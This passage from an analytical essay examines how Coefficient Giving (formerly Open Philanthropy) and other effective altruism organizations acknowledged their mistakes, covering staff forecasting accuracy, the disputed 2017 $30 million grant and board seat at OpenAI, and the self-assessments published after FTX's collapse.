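| 2025 | Spent too slowly on technical AI safety | Too little |
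| 2025 | Was slow to hire for AI information security | Too little |
| 2025 | He did not predict the political backlash | Unclear |
| 2026 | He expected AI progress to slow down | Too little |

In five of the eight errors, Coefficient Giving did too little or underestimated a problem it now wants to spend more on. Berger similarly wrote in an essay for Stanford Social Innovation Review that some of the organization's largest regrets "are not investing in neglected areas sooner". In that essay, he did not mention any grants that the organization regretted making.

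Such errors are convenient for a growing funder to admit, because the remedy is more money and staff. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025. In 2026 it planned to hire about 70 people and was on track to give away $2 billion. It also expects many new donors. According to Smith, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that planned stock market listings by OpenAI and Anthropic could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger estimated that this might produce around $40 billion in giving each year. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes how much of the field's future money depends on those listings. A wealthy Anthropic employee who reads that Coefficient Giving was right about AI but had too few people and spent too little has a good reason to donate. All three of Berger's letters also invite readers to apply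 for jobs.

The simplest reply is that these really were the organization's biggest errors. In hits-based giving, missed opportunities matter more than failed grants, so a funder that sincerely believes in it should mostly regret what it did not do. Todd found that AI has advanced faster than nearly all forecasters expected, and anyone who underestimated its progress would probably have spent too little on making it safe. A former member of Coefficient Giving's AI policy team wrote in 2026 that promising proposals were regularly rejected or left waiting because there were too few staff to assess them. The writer was encouraging people to become grantmakers and so had a motive to stress the shortage, but was also in a position to see it.

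Self-interest and sincere belief in hits-based giving would therefore lead to much the same letters, so the pattern alone can't show which one produced them. Admissions that only a sincere writer would make are better evidence. The discussion of Wytham Abbey is some evidence of sincerity, but the press had already made it famous, so leaving it out would have looked evasive. It would be stronger evidence if Coefficient Giving listed AI safety grants that did harm, or that it now thinks it should not have made given what it knew at the time. None of the three letters names such a grant, and none discusses the 2017 grant to OpenAI, the most obvious candidate.

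Concern for grantees may explain part of this silence, since naming a failed grant embarrasses its recipients. Nuño Sempere kept most of his verdicts on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants private for this reason. Tuna said in her interview that some science grants had "stalled or failed to produce meaningful results", without saying which. But Coefficient Giving could protect grantees and still publish aggregate figures, such as the share of its 2019 AI safety grants that it would make again.

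### Open Philanthropy's own forecasts

Open Philanthropy's staff often record predictions when they recommend a grant, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach some milestone within a year, and later mark them true or false. The organization's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analyses the combined results up to March 2022, which help to separate judgment from luck.

| Predictions | Number |
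|---|---|
| Made | 2,850 |
| Due for scoring | 1,345 |
| Scored true or false | 743 |
| Came true | 382 |

Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% prediction scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.250, and Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. Untrained participants in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a research project on forecasting, scored about 0.21, though on different questions. In about a quarter of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, staff did no better than they would have by always answering 50%.

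A Brier score combines two skills. One is calibration, which staff were fairly good at except when they were nearly certain. Only slightly more than half of the eight predictions they made with more than 90% confidence came true. That is a small sample, but a forecaster who was rightly 95% sure of each prediction would get three or more wrong less than 1% of the time. When readers asked about overconfidence more generally, Prieto ran further tests and found weak evidence of it across all confidence levels. One reader suggested that staff who want a grant approved have a reason to sound confident about it.

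The other skill is resolution, which means giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Staff scored only 0.037, where 0 is the worst possible score and 0.25 the best. Prieto thought the score was low because staff usually spent seconds or minutes on each forecast, and he wasn't sure that spending more time would be worth it.

Good calibration supports the claim that a failed long shot was bad luck. If events that staff give a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time, outsiders have some reason to believe them when they say that a failed grant had a 20% chance of success. The low resolution is less encouraging, because a hits-based funder depends on telling promising long shots from hopeless ones. But staff presumably think much harder about which grants to make than about these quick predictions, so their choices may be better than their scores suggest.

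The predictions also cover only part of what matters. Half had time horizons of two years or less, and only 13% had horizons of at least four years. Many were about modest steps, such as whether a grantee would hire staff in two more countries. One of Prieto's examples gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, an outcome partly under its own control. None of Prieto's examples tested whether a grant had made a catastrophe less likely.

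Staff usually scored their own predictions, and 45% of the predictions already due had not been marked true or false. Prieto warned that these weaknesses could bias the results. GiveWell later did a similar exercise with 198 of the 660 forecasts it had made between 2021 and 2023, and concluded that its score was reasonable but that it still had a lot of work to do. Berger wrote in his 2025 letter that staff still make and track predictions, but none of his three letters gives an updated score. An update would be especially useful for AI safety, where he says the organization's expectations were wrong.

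### Outside critics

Critics of Coefficient Giving's AI safety work have worried about how it chooses grants as well as how quickly it makes them. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had run an AI advocacy group, looked up the AI safety staff of five large funders, including Open Philanthropy. The critic found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation, and argued that the funders judged most AI policy proposals informally, without written criteria. Traditional funders often publish a scoring sheet that gives a set number of points for each goal, so applicants know what they have to achieve and staff can't easily favour projects they like. The critic also thought this informality had led funders to support too much research and too little political advocacy.

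The critic, whose group depended on such funding, isn't a neutral judge. Karnofsky had already argued that a scoring sheet favours projects whose value is easy to explain, and that the biggest hits may not be among them. But the critic would have let funders overrule a score as long as they wrote down why. A record like that would have made Berger's disappointment with earlier research easier to assess, because anyone with access to it could have compared each project's goals with its results.

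Others fear that the next mistake will be the opposite of the ones Berger regrets. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, wrote that the field might be back in a period of "freewheeling" grantmaking like that of 2022, and asked readers to list the most harmful grants from that time. Young was writing about funders in general, but Coefficient Giving is also trying to expand quickly. In September 2026 it was advertising for founders to start ambitious AI safety projects through its *Project Tailwind*. If it has concluded from its past errors that it should move faster and take more risks, it will need some other way to notice when it is moving too fast.

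Outsiders may find it harder to notice Coefficient Giving's mistakes because its public database generally leaves out grants funded by donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz, and the pair's share of its giving is shrinking. Berger warned in 2025 that the database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of the organization's work and might be retired.

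## The 2017 grant to OpenAI: a decision without a published verdict

Berger's letters leave out one of the most disputed grants in AI safety. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab and later the maker of ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy explained its reasons at length and said it would review the results, but it does not seem to have published a verdict. The people responsible have since defended the grant, mostly in a podcast interview and some forum comments.

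### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Under the grant, OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years, to spend as it liked. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership, although it thought money for OpenAI would probably do some good even without it. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the partnership in reply.

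Open Philanthropy thought it was very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred being able to respond to many possible futures over betting on one line of research. It expected AI safety to matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be "an extraordinarily important organization" in that case. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for more alignment research and more analysis of future policy problems.

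Open Philanthropy's prediction about OpenAI was good. When OpenAI was little more than a year old, Open Philanthropy named only OpenAI and DeepMind as the labs that best fitted its criteria, with a third company, Vicarious, as a possibility. That list could easily have been wrong, so it is better evidence of foresight than the "at least 10%" forecast that Berger quoted in 2025.

Open Philanthropy wrote much less about what could go wrong. It mentioned an earlier disagreement with OpenAI about distributing AI widely, and said it would not be surprised by more. It did not discuss whether $30 million might speed up the development of dangerous AI, or whether its support would reassure people who ought to be wary of OpenAI. A year earlier, in his essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky had warned against ignoring the damage a project could plausibly do. Open Philanthropy's staff may have considered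 these dangers in private. OpenAI's staff reviewed the grant page before it was published, which probably made Open Philanthropy less frank about OpenAI.

The page also disclosed close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely because of its technical advisers' views. It did not say which advisers, so it is unclear whether they included the two OpenAI researchers.

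Those ties later affected the board seat. The Amodeis left OpenAI and helped start Anthropic, a competitor. In 2021 Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board, citing a potential conflict of interest. Nobody could have predicted Anthropic in 2017, but Open Philanthropy could have foreseen that a director with friends and family in the same small industry might have to step down. Open Philanthropy may still have had some influence afterward, because Helen Toner, one of its former analysts, joined the board around the same time. Whether Karnofsky recommended her is speculation.

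### No published review

In 2017, Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year, and a more thorough one after three years to decide whether to renew the grant. It did not promise to publish these reviews, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving appears to have published any. An EA Forum user searched for a review, found nothing and asked other readers for help.

The same user guessed that Open Philanthropy had reached a negative conclusion, because its database showed no further grants to OpenAI. But a funder that was happy with the partnership might also have stopped giving, since OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019 and could then raise money from investors.

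### Karnofsky's answer

In January 2023, about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky on his podcast about grants that might do harm, giving OpenAI as an example (*Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*). Karnofsky said he disagreed that the OpenAI grant had been net negative, "but I don't know". He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI had also done good things, set important precedents, and was probably more concerned about the risks than whichever company would otherwise have taken its place. He added that the grant had secured a role in OpenAI's early decisions, and that this had brought benefits.

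His overall verdict is unclear. According to the transcript, he does not look back on the grant as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". He may have meant that it was neither, or the transcript may contain a stray "don't", in which case he was calling it one of the better ones.

Karnofsky's defence was mainly that the results were mixed. This is hard to refute, because OpenAI is important enough to have done a lot of good and a lot of harm, and nobody can observe what it would have become without the grant. He did point out that judging OpenAI is different from judging the grant, but he didn't name a decision that OpenAI made differently because he was on its board, which would have been useful evidence about the grant.

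No fuller public answer from him is easy to find. He now works at Anthropic, as Robert Wiblin mentions when introducing a later interview with him. He would be an awkward judge of the grant because he has his own decision to defend, and because calling it a mistake on the grounds that OpenAI turned out badly would mean criticizing his employer's competitor.

### Would OpenAI have had the money anyway?

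Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, has defended it on the EA Forum against critics who, he thought, wrongly believed that Open Philanthropy had helped bring OpenAI into existence. After looking back at messages from around 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought it more likely that OpenAI would have needed new money sooner and created its for-profit company earlier, or that its other donors would have given more. He hoped that the grant had slowed AI progress.

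He is right that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, since it launched in 2015. But another commenter replied that critics often have in mind a world where OpenAI still exists but progresses more slowly, because it has less money or has to accept worse terms from investors.

That depends on how much money OpenAI could get elsewhere. Moskovitz noted that its original backers had pledged up to $1 billion, which OpenAI could in theory have drawn on. But OpenAI says only about $130 million of that ever arrived, according to *Non-profit motives*. Even Elon Musk, its main early funder, gave only about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*. The $30 million grant was large relative to these amounts.

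One of Moskovitz's critics compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract large investors. With these invented numbers, the effect of an extra $30 million depends on how many draws the lab can already afford.

| Money without the grant | Chance of success without the grant | Chance with the grant |
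|---|---|---|
| $970 million | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| $100 million | 63% | 73% |
| None | 0% | 26% |

The grant made almost no difference if OpenAI really had a billion dollars, but it mattered if OpenAI had about $100 million. Moskovitz rejected the urn comparison. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, where investors put in money because they liked the story and saw smaller signs of progress, so he argued that a lab did not need one spectacular result to raise money. His objection is fair, but small signs of progress cost money too. His better argument is that other donors would have filled the gap, though this is far from certain because so little of the original pledge arrived.

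### Influence that nobody can describe

Moskovitz also wrote that he wasn't sure what he could share about the board seat "for legal reasons". He said only that Karnofsky had made room for concerns about safety and governance and had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. In the same discussion, a commenter recalled a remark by Ajeya Cotra, who had found the inflated impact figures at 80,000 Hours. As the commenter remembered it, Cotra said the grant had led to positive changes that she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement.

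This last report is second-hand and comes from memory. Directors have duties of confidentiality, so their silence isn't suspicious. But an outsider would probably hear much the same thing whether Karnofsky had changed a great deal at OpenAI or very little, so hearing it should not make them much more confident in the grant.

Confidentiality also can't explain all the missing information. In 2017 Open Philanthropy listed the questions it planned to ask about the grant, and it could answer most of them in a sentence each without describing any board meetings.

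| Open Philanthropy's question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Has the partnership changed what OpenAI does, or what Open Philanthropy thinks? | Karnofsky and Moskovitz mention benefits but no specific decision. |
| Is OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups? | Clearly yes |
| How far do Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders agree about the main risks? | None |
| Is OpenAI a significant positive force for reducing those risks? | Karnofsky called it "highly debatable" in 2023. |

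Without a review, other people have changed their judgments of the grant as news about OpenAI came out. When OpenAI promised computing power for superintelligence research in July 2023, a commenter on the EA Forum wrote that the grant had been worthwhile. The team that was meant to receive the computing power lasted less than a year. In November 2023, the day after OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and days before he returned, someone wrote in another comment that as of 5:36 p.m. the grant "still seems like a good bet".

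### Could anyone have known in 2017?

A month after the grant was announced, Hoffman (2017) criticized it in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He was responding to people who thought the seat was cheap because $30 million was only 3% of what donors had pledged to OpenAI. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else, most likely Open Philanthropy's public support. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He expected people deciding a year later where to put their resources to take the grant as an endorsement.

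Some readers thought Hoffman was too cynical, since OpenAI had famous founders and plenty of talented applicants and hardly needed a foundation's approval. Another reader replied that OpenAI might not yet have received the money its donors had pledged, so $30 million might matter to it. Hoffman answered that this would be no better, because Open Philanthropy would then have substantially expanded an organization that he thought was making AI more dangerous.

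Hoffman's dilemma is a problem for Moskovitz's defence. The less OpenAI needed the money, the less reason it had to let a donor constrain it. Moskovitz said that Altman's attitude was that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join but that it was no problem if it declined, and that giving a major funder a seat is a small concession for a young organization. If so, the seat probably didn't give Karnofsky much power over decisions that Altman cared about. He may still have persuaded people, which is what Open Philanthropy had said it wanted. Good advice can be worth far more than $30 million if the organization becomes important enough.

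The argument became much angrier in 2024, after several people working on safety left OpenAI. A post on LessWrong argued that OpenAI was putting progress ahead of safety, and that this was the default outcome because people and companies rarely turn down huge profits and power. It concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant should be allowed "anywhere near AI Safety decision making in the future". One critic summarized the post's position as being that the grant was so obviously bad in advance that everyone involved should lose credibility, and the writer agreed with that summary.

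The critic accepted that such an argument could work in principle but did not think the author had made it. The author had argued partly that the grant did little for OpenAI's governance, since the board failed to remove Altman. But traders on prediction markets had thought it plausible that he would stay out. If he had, the critic said, the author would not have called the board's influence underwhelming. Baron and Hershey's subjects made the same kind of error when they thought less of a gambler because of where a roulette wheel stopped.

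The author replied that Open Philanthropy knew OpenAI much better than people betting on a website. That is true, but it doesn't show what Open Philanthropy could have known in 2017 about a boardroom fight six years later. Moskovitz later said that it is very hard to remove someone from power without a "smoking gun", and gave Altman as an example. If that was already obvious in 2017, a board seat was worth less than it appeared.

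Some of the author's other arguments don't depend on the outcome. OpenAI was openly trying to build AGI, and anyone could see that success would give it a huge incentive to break its promises. Another commenter had been warning since 2018 that trying to influence AI companies from within would fail because of incentives like these. Defenders noted that OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time of the grant, with no shareholders demanding a profit, though a nonprofit can also seek wealth and power. One defender thought the attempt had probably done more harm than good but had looked "great" in advance.

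The author did not show that the grant was obviously bad. Thoughtful people disagreed about it in 2017, and Open Philanthropy had correctly seen how important OpenAI might become. A narrower criticism is better supported and doesn't depend on knowing what happened in 2023. Open Philanthropy published a long argument for giving $30 million to a company trying to build AGI, but left out the most serious objection.

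Another commenter thought that $30 million could still have been a bargain for a board seat at what became a leading AI company, and that the real mistake was the later failure to keep the seat. Open Philanthropy's defenders have said almost nothing about this. A proper review would have to judge several decisions separately, including the choice of Karnofsky for the seat and the plan, if there was one, for replacing him.

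### Learning without blame

One reader objected to the LessWrong post because it called for punishment before anyone had investigated. The reader recommended a blameless post-mortem, a practice that began in medicine and aviation and that software companies have adopted. After something goes wrong, the people involved explain what they did and why, and investigators look for faults in the system instead of culprits. The investigators assume that everyone meant well and acted properly on the information they had. The reader quoted a guide in which Google's engineers warn that people who fear punishment will hide problems.

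This fits the OpenAI grant in some ways. Only Karnofsky and a few others know what happened on the board, and they have little reason to talk to people who want to end their careers. The reader also thought that someone who has made a large mistake has probably learned from it, and that a field that dismissed its leaders after every failure would always have inexperienced leaders.

Another commenter worried about the effect on future grants. People notice grants that go badly but rarely notice the ones a funder was too timid to make. If people lose their jobs over failed grants but face no penalty for missed opportunities, they will choose safe, mediocre projects. Berger's letters express regret about this kind of caution. The commenter suggested punishing people only for funding work whose harm was clear in advance, not for funding a long shot that failed.

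Opponents of the blameless approach asked whom Karnofsky and Christiano were accountable to. At Google, an engineer who describes an error still has a manager, who can order repairs and will notice if the engineer keeps causing failures. Open Philanthropy mainly answered to Tuna and Moskovitz, and Moskovitz is one of the grant's defenders. He has also written that no other foundation has forums devoted to criticizing its grants. That is a fair point, but people on a forum can't demand documents or interview directors.

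A second objection was that refusing to blame anyone discards information about whose judgment to trust. This matters more for a funder than for a software company, because engineers can often prevent a repeat of an error with an automatic check, while hits-based giving relies on the judgment of a few people. Donors deciding whether to back the funder's next big bet need to know how good that judgment is. The blameless method can't be used to assess it, because the method assumes from the start that everyone acted reasonably on what they knew, which is the point in dispute.

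One commenter proposed judging leaders by how they treated people who disagreed with them. Leaders who turned out to be wrong could keep their jobs if they had said that the decision was difficult and that others might reasonably oppose it, but not if they had used their influence to silence or ridicule opponents. Open Philanthropy does fairly well by this standard. It disclosed the personal ties, admitted that it had disagreed with OpenAI and wrote down questions by which others could judge the grant. But it did not engage publicly with the argument that the grant could make AI more dangerous, and it has not published answers to its own questions.

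Supporters of blameless post-mortems are probably right that threats would not produce a better account. The LessWrong critic could not have carried them out anyway, since Open Philanthropy funded much of the field. But people accept blameless post-mortems because they expect to learn from them, and outsiders have learned very little from the defences of this grant. A truly blameless one would also be hard to write, because everybody knows who sat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy, so leaving out the name would not protect anyone the way it protects a nurse in a hospital's error report.

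## One shock, several explanations: statements after the collapse of FTX

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 was harder to avoid discussing than Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy could put off judging. Several organizations with very different ties to FTX had to explain the collapse, so their self-assessments are easier to compare than accounts of unrelated mistakes.

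FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a billionaire whom 80,000 Hours had encouraged to earn to give. His foundation's Future Fund opened in February 2022 and quickly became a major funder of work on AI safety and other catastrophic risks. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. On 10 November, Bankman-Fried apologized on Twitter, saying that he "should have done better" (Fortune, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted him of fraud, although he had apologized only for a mistake, which shows that an apology proves little by itself.

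Bankman-Fried deceived many people, so the organizations had good reason to blame him. But his deception mainly explains why they didn't discover the fraud. It explains less well why they praised him in public, or why they didn't ask more questions before relying on his money.

### The first statements

The Future Fund's staff, who were closest to Bankman-Fried, spoke first. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and William MacAskill, a philosopher and the best-known advocate of effective altruism, advised the fund. They and three colleagues resigned on 10 November, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022).

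In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues condemned deception "to the extent that" FTX's leaders may have engaged in it. They also apologized to people whose grants the fund would probably never pay. They did not mention what they had done to check on FTX before joining its foundation. The omission is understandable, since they were still following the news online when they wrote the statement, but they knew more about their own checks than about any other part of the story.

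80,000 Hours' *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) came out a week later and was similarly conditional, condemning any immoral or illegal actions "that may have taken place". 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had celebrated Bankman-Fried's apparent success and held him up as an example. It didn't yet call this a mistake, but promised to think about how it should have acted differently.

In his first statement, *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill (2022) wrote that he had known people worried about the misuse of effective altruism's ideas, but had thought such harm speculative and unlikely. He concluded, "I was probably wrong." He also expressed shame at having trusted Bankman-Fried.

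### 80,000 Hours on publicity

80,000 Hours became much more direct within a few months. In February 2023, its interim chief executive, Brenton Mayer, wrote that it deeply regretted "putting our trust in" Bankman-Fried. On its mistakes page, 80,000 Hours now says it should not have featured him so prominently. It also regrets parts of how it handled a podcast interview in which it introduced him as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects (longtermism aims to improve the long-term future).

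In a follow-up that May, 80,000 Hours (2023) described changes to its advice as well as its publicity. It had made Bankman-Fried a negative example in its article on earning to give, and replaced some talk of doing "the most good" with talk of doing more good. It thought his willingness to maximize good results at the expense of everything else had plausibly contributed to FTX's collapse. It had also slightly reduced its emphasis on joining the effective altruism community. These changes suggest that it wanted to do more than limit the damage, since it could have apologized for choosing a bad role model without revising its ideas.

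Still, 80,000 Hours stood by "the vast majority" of its advice, and it has not said whether featuring Bankman-Fried was a mistake given what it knew at the time. It did answer that question for its data breach and its missing newsletter box, which mattered far less. It now does more vetting of the people it features, which implies that it did too little before. But it doesn't say what better vetting would have found, so readers can't tell whether it missed warning signs or there were none to find.

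### Open Philanthropy on forecasting

Open Philanthropy had the most distance from FTX. Alexander Berger wrote in his March 2024 letter that it had never received donations from FTX, the Future Fund or anyone who worked there. He also quoted Holden Karnofsky's warning, published shortly before the collapse, against embracing effective altruism's core ideas "without limits or reservations". This was a good warning about a way of thinking, but it wasn't about FTX's business.

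The two funders were closer than the absence of donations suggests. They supported some of the same organizations, and Beckstead had handled Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Open Philanthropy also helped some of the groups that the Future Fund left without money.

Berger's main admission concerned a forecast that the Future Fund would eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, which he called very wrong in hindsight. When the fund disappeared, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of future spending on catastrophic risks by more than half.

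The forecast may still have been reasonable. In March 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on customers' money within a year at 1.3%. A more worried member of the effective altruism community put the yearly risk of customers losing money at 5%. If those risks had stayed constant for ten years, FTX would have had an 88% chance of surviving by the first estimate and 60% by the second. Even the worried forecaster could therefore have expected FTX to give away a great deal of money. Berger did not say what chance of collapse his staff had allowed for, which readers would need to know to judge the forecast.

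This error was also easy for him to admit, because investors and the financial press had overestimated FTX too, and expecting too much money from another funder is less embarrassing than vouching for a fraudster.

### Effective Ventures on governance

Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and about ten other projects, was in much more trouble. It had accepted FTX money and was counting on millions more. Two of its trustees, Beckstead and MacAskill, had roles at the FTX Foundation. FTX's bankruptcy estate might sue to recover past donations. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into Effective Ventures' British arm.

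The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) includes a section on FTX on its mistakes page, but it names no error of its own there and omits the page's usual explanation of "How we fell short". CEA writes that the behaviour of FTX's executives has caused it to reflect on its principles, and reports that an outside investigation cleared everyone at Effective Ventures of knowing about the fraud.

A far more detailed account came out in October 2024, almost two years after the collapse. Zachary Robinson had become chief executive of Effective Ventures' American arm in January 2023 and of CEA a year later, though he was writing only for himself. Robinson (2024), in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, admitted that:

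- some projects had spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, which he called a "clear mistake"
- Effective Ventures had outgrown its management, with no chief executive and only one in-house lawyer, hired in July 2022
- it had a policy for checking donors, but he could not tell how much effort anyone had put into it
- it had a policy on conflicts of interest, but trustees did not discuss it regularly or encourage each other to step aside.

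Spending money before it arrives is risky even when the donor is honest, so this holds whether or not anyone could have detected the fraud. Robinson also wrote that people had found it hard to distinguish mistakes from "reasonable decisions that had serious costs", and he tried to separate the two throughout.

Most of these errors were internal and fixable, and new policies had already addressed them. Most were also made by other people, because Robinson arrived after the collapse and both of the charity's boards had since changed completely. Research on attribution would predict this pattern. But Robinson also criticized his own time in charge. He thought the charity should have hired more people during the crisis, and he had dropped a half-written public explanation of why its staff were saying so little. He was also more critical of its handling of conflicts of interest than the Charity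 Commission, which found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over FTX funds.

Under Robinson's reforms, Effective Ventures now checks the background of anyone who gives or seems likely to give more than $50,000. He thought this would probably not have exposed FTX, because exposing it would have taken at least a financial audit by experts. This admission is probably true. It makes his reforms look less impressive, but it also partly excuses the earlier lack of checks.

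The outside investigation is harder to assess. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. The investigation and related work cost over $750,000 in legal fees. In *EV updates*, Robinson (2023) announced that Mintz had found no evidence that the charity's leaders knew about the criminal fraud. Effective Ventures has not published the report because doing so could reveal what people said in confidence and give up legal protections.

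The published finding is reassuring but narrow, because someone could have known nothing about stolen deposits and still have heard that Bankman-Fried was dishonest. Robinson opposed a further public investigation, arguing that witnesses would want anonymity and that readers would not trust vague, anonymous findings. He may be right, but outsiders then have only a one-line result from a very large collection of evidence.

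### MacAskill on trust

The most personal account is MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX*, which he published in April 2024 with two podcast interviews. He wrote that people he had considered friends and allies had lied to him "extensively", and that, given what people now knew, trusting Bankman-Fried and his colleagues was "obviously a mistake". Beyond this judgment in hindsight, he said he had been too trusting at other times in his life, and too quick to assume that anyone who seemed to be part of effective altruism was honest. He expected this to take a long time to improve. Few other admissions discussed so far describe a lasting weakness in the writer that has no easy remedy.

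He named other errors too. He hated that his public praise of Bankman-Fried had helped Bankman-Fried's reputation. He had also been a trustee of Effective Ventures and an adviser to the Future Fund while being the movement's most visible advocate. When FTX collapsed, the first two roles prevented him from acting as an advocate. He wished he had begun recruiting a larger board, and preparing to leave it, as early as 2017 or 2018.

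MacAskill was much more defensive about the early warnings. Before FTX, Bankman-Fried had founded a trading firm, Alameda Research. In early 2018, several of its senior staff tried to buy him out, and left when he refused. They told MacAskill that he was reckless, bad at managing conflict and inclined to double down after losses. MacAskill called this "absolutely a foreshadowing" in hindsight, but gave several reasons why it had not worried him more by late 2021:

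- The people who left had predicted that Alameda would fail, and instead it and FTX became enormously successful.
- The main investor involved in the dispute had kept some money in Alameda.
- Former critics later traded on FTX, advised the Future Fund or accepted its grants.

MacAskill asked several of the people who had left to check his account, and they said it was accurate. One former employee wrote that saying anything harsher about Bankman-Fried before the collapse would have felt like failing to learn from having been wrong about Alameda.

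This looks like outcome bias in Bankman-Fried's favour. FTX's apparent success was evidence that he was a better businessman than his critics had thought, but little evidence that he was honest. So MacAskill's defence depends on what the critics had told him. He remembers complaints about management and risk, but *Time* magazine reported that former staff had also raised ethical concerns with him. A commenter on his post quoted a document in which the former staff had written that Bankman-Fried would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". MacAskill did not say whether he had heard this at the time.

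Others in the community remember hearing very different things. One commenter on the Future Fund's resignation statement had asked leaders about Bankman-Fried in 2021 and heard only that Alameda's early days had ended in a "hard breakup". Another wrote that almost everyone they had talked to told them to assume Bankman-Fried lied more than most people, though nobody expected fraud on this scale. The commenter said those people had seemed afraid of retaliation. The commenter's organization had accepted a Future Fund grant anyway.

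A critic of MacAskill's post thought that the former staff's later dealings with FTX proved nothing, because staying on good terms with Bankman-Fried meant keeping access to money. That is too strong, since some of them kept their own savings on the exchange. But it is a good reason not to treat a grant application as evidence that the applicant thought well of Bankman-Fried's character.

MacAskill also described what he knew about Bankman-Fried's lifestyle. He had praised Bankman-Fried for driving a Corolla and had also visited the luxury complex in the Bahamas where Bankman-Fried lived. A senior colleague of Bankman-Fried's told MacAskill that nowhere else on the islands suited the company's needs. MacAskill found this credible and reasoned that a tenth of a $30 million penthouse was a tiny fraction of a $20 billion fortune. When he listened to the 80,000 Hours interview again after the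 collapse, he noticed Bankman-Fried saying that he liked nice apartments.

The biggest gap in MacAskill's account is what the Future Fund's team asked about how FTX was run. FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer, and MacAskill thought it would have helped a lot to know how badly it was run. A fund that depended entirely on the company could have asked about these things without suspecting a crime. One commenter asked whether anyone had, and what checks Beckstead had made. MacAskill's post covers neither question. He does recall that a successful cryptocurrency investor told him "He is a god" when he asked about Bankman-Fried before he began advising the fund.

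### What the lawyers advised

Lawyers' objections delayed MacAskill's public statement about FTX for months. He drafted a post soon after the collapse, but his personal legal advisers strongly opposed publishing it. They expected things to be clearer by January 2023, then kept moving the date. By March he had another post ready, but Mintz objected that it might influence witnesses in its investigation. He recalls the firm saying that publishing the draft might lead it to consider resigning. In 2024 he still described speaking about FTX as "walking through a minefield", because even a baseless lawsuit could be expensive.

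Effective Ventures also required staff and trustees of all its projects, including 80,000 Hours and CEA, to get central approval for any public statement about FTX in November and December 2022. Robinson explained that one project's statement could get every other project sued, and that for some time the charity did not know how much FTX money it held. It relaxed most of the rules in February 2023, the same month Mayer expressed regret for trusting Bankman-Fried. The timing may be a coincidence, since prosecutors had charged Bankman-Fried in December, but it is a reason not to read too much into the cautious wording of the first statement.

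Robinson wrote that the people in charge had been "fairly confident" all along that the policy was too strict. When they pressed their outside lawyers for reasons, they often found the advice was broader than necessary, but they were too busy to work out which restrictions to drop. Robinson thought the policy had seriously damaged the community's understanding of what happened, but he remained very unsure whether adopting it was a mistake.

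Legal restrictions also make silence harder to interpret. Suppose that someone with nothing to hide would publicly deny a damaging claim 75% of the time, and someone with something to hide never would. An observer who starts at even odds should become 80% confident that a silent person is hiding something. But if lawyers have told everyone not to comment, the observer learns nothing from silence and should stay at 50%. The policy may therefore have protected people from suspicion as well as lawsuits, whether they were innocent or had ignored a warning.

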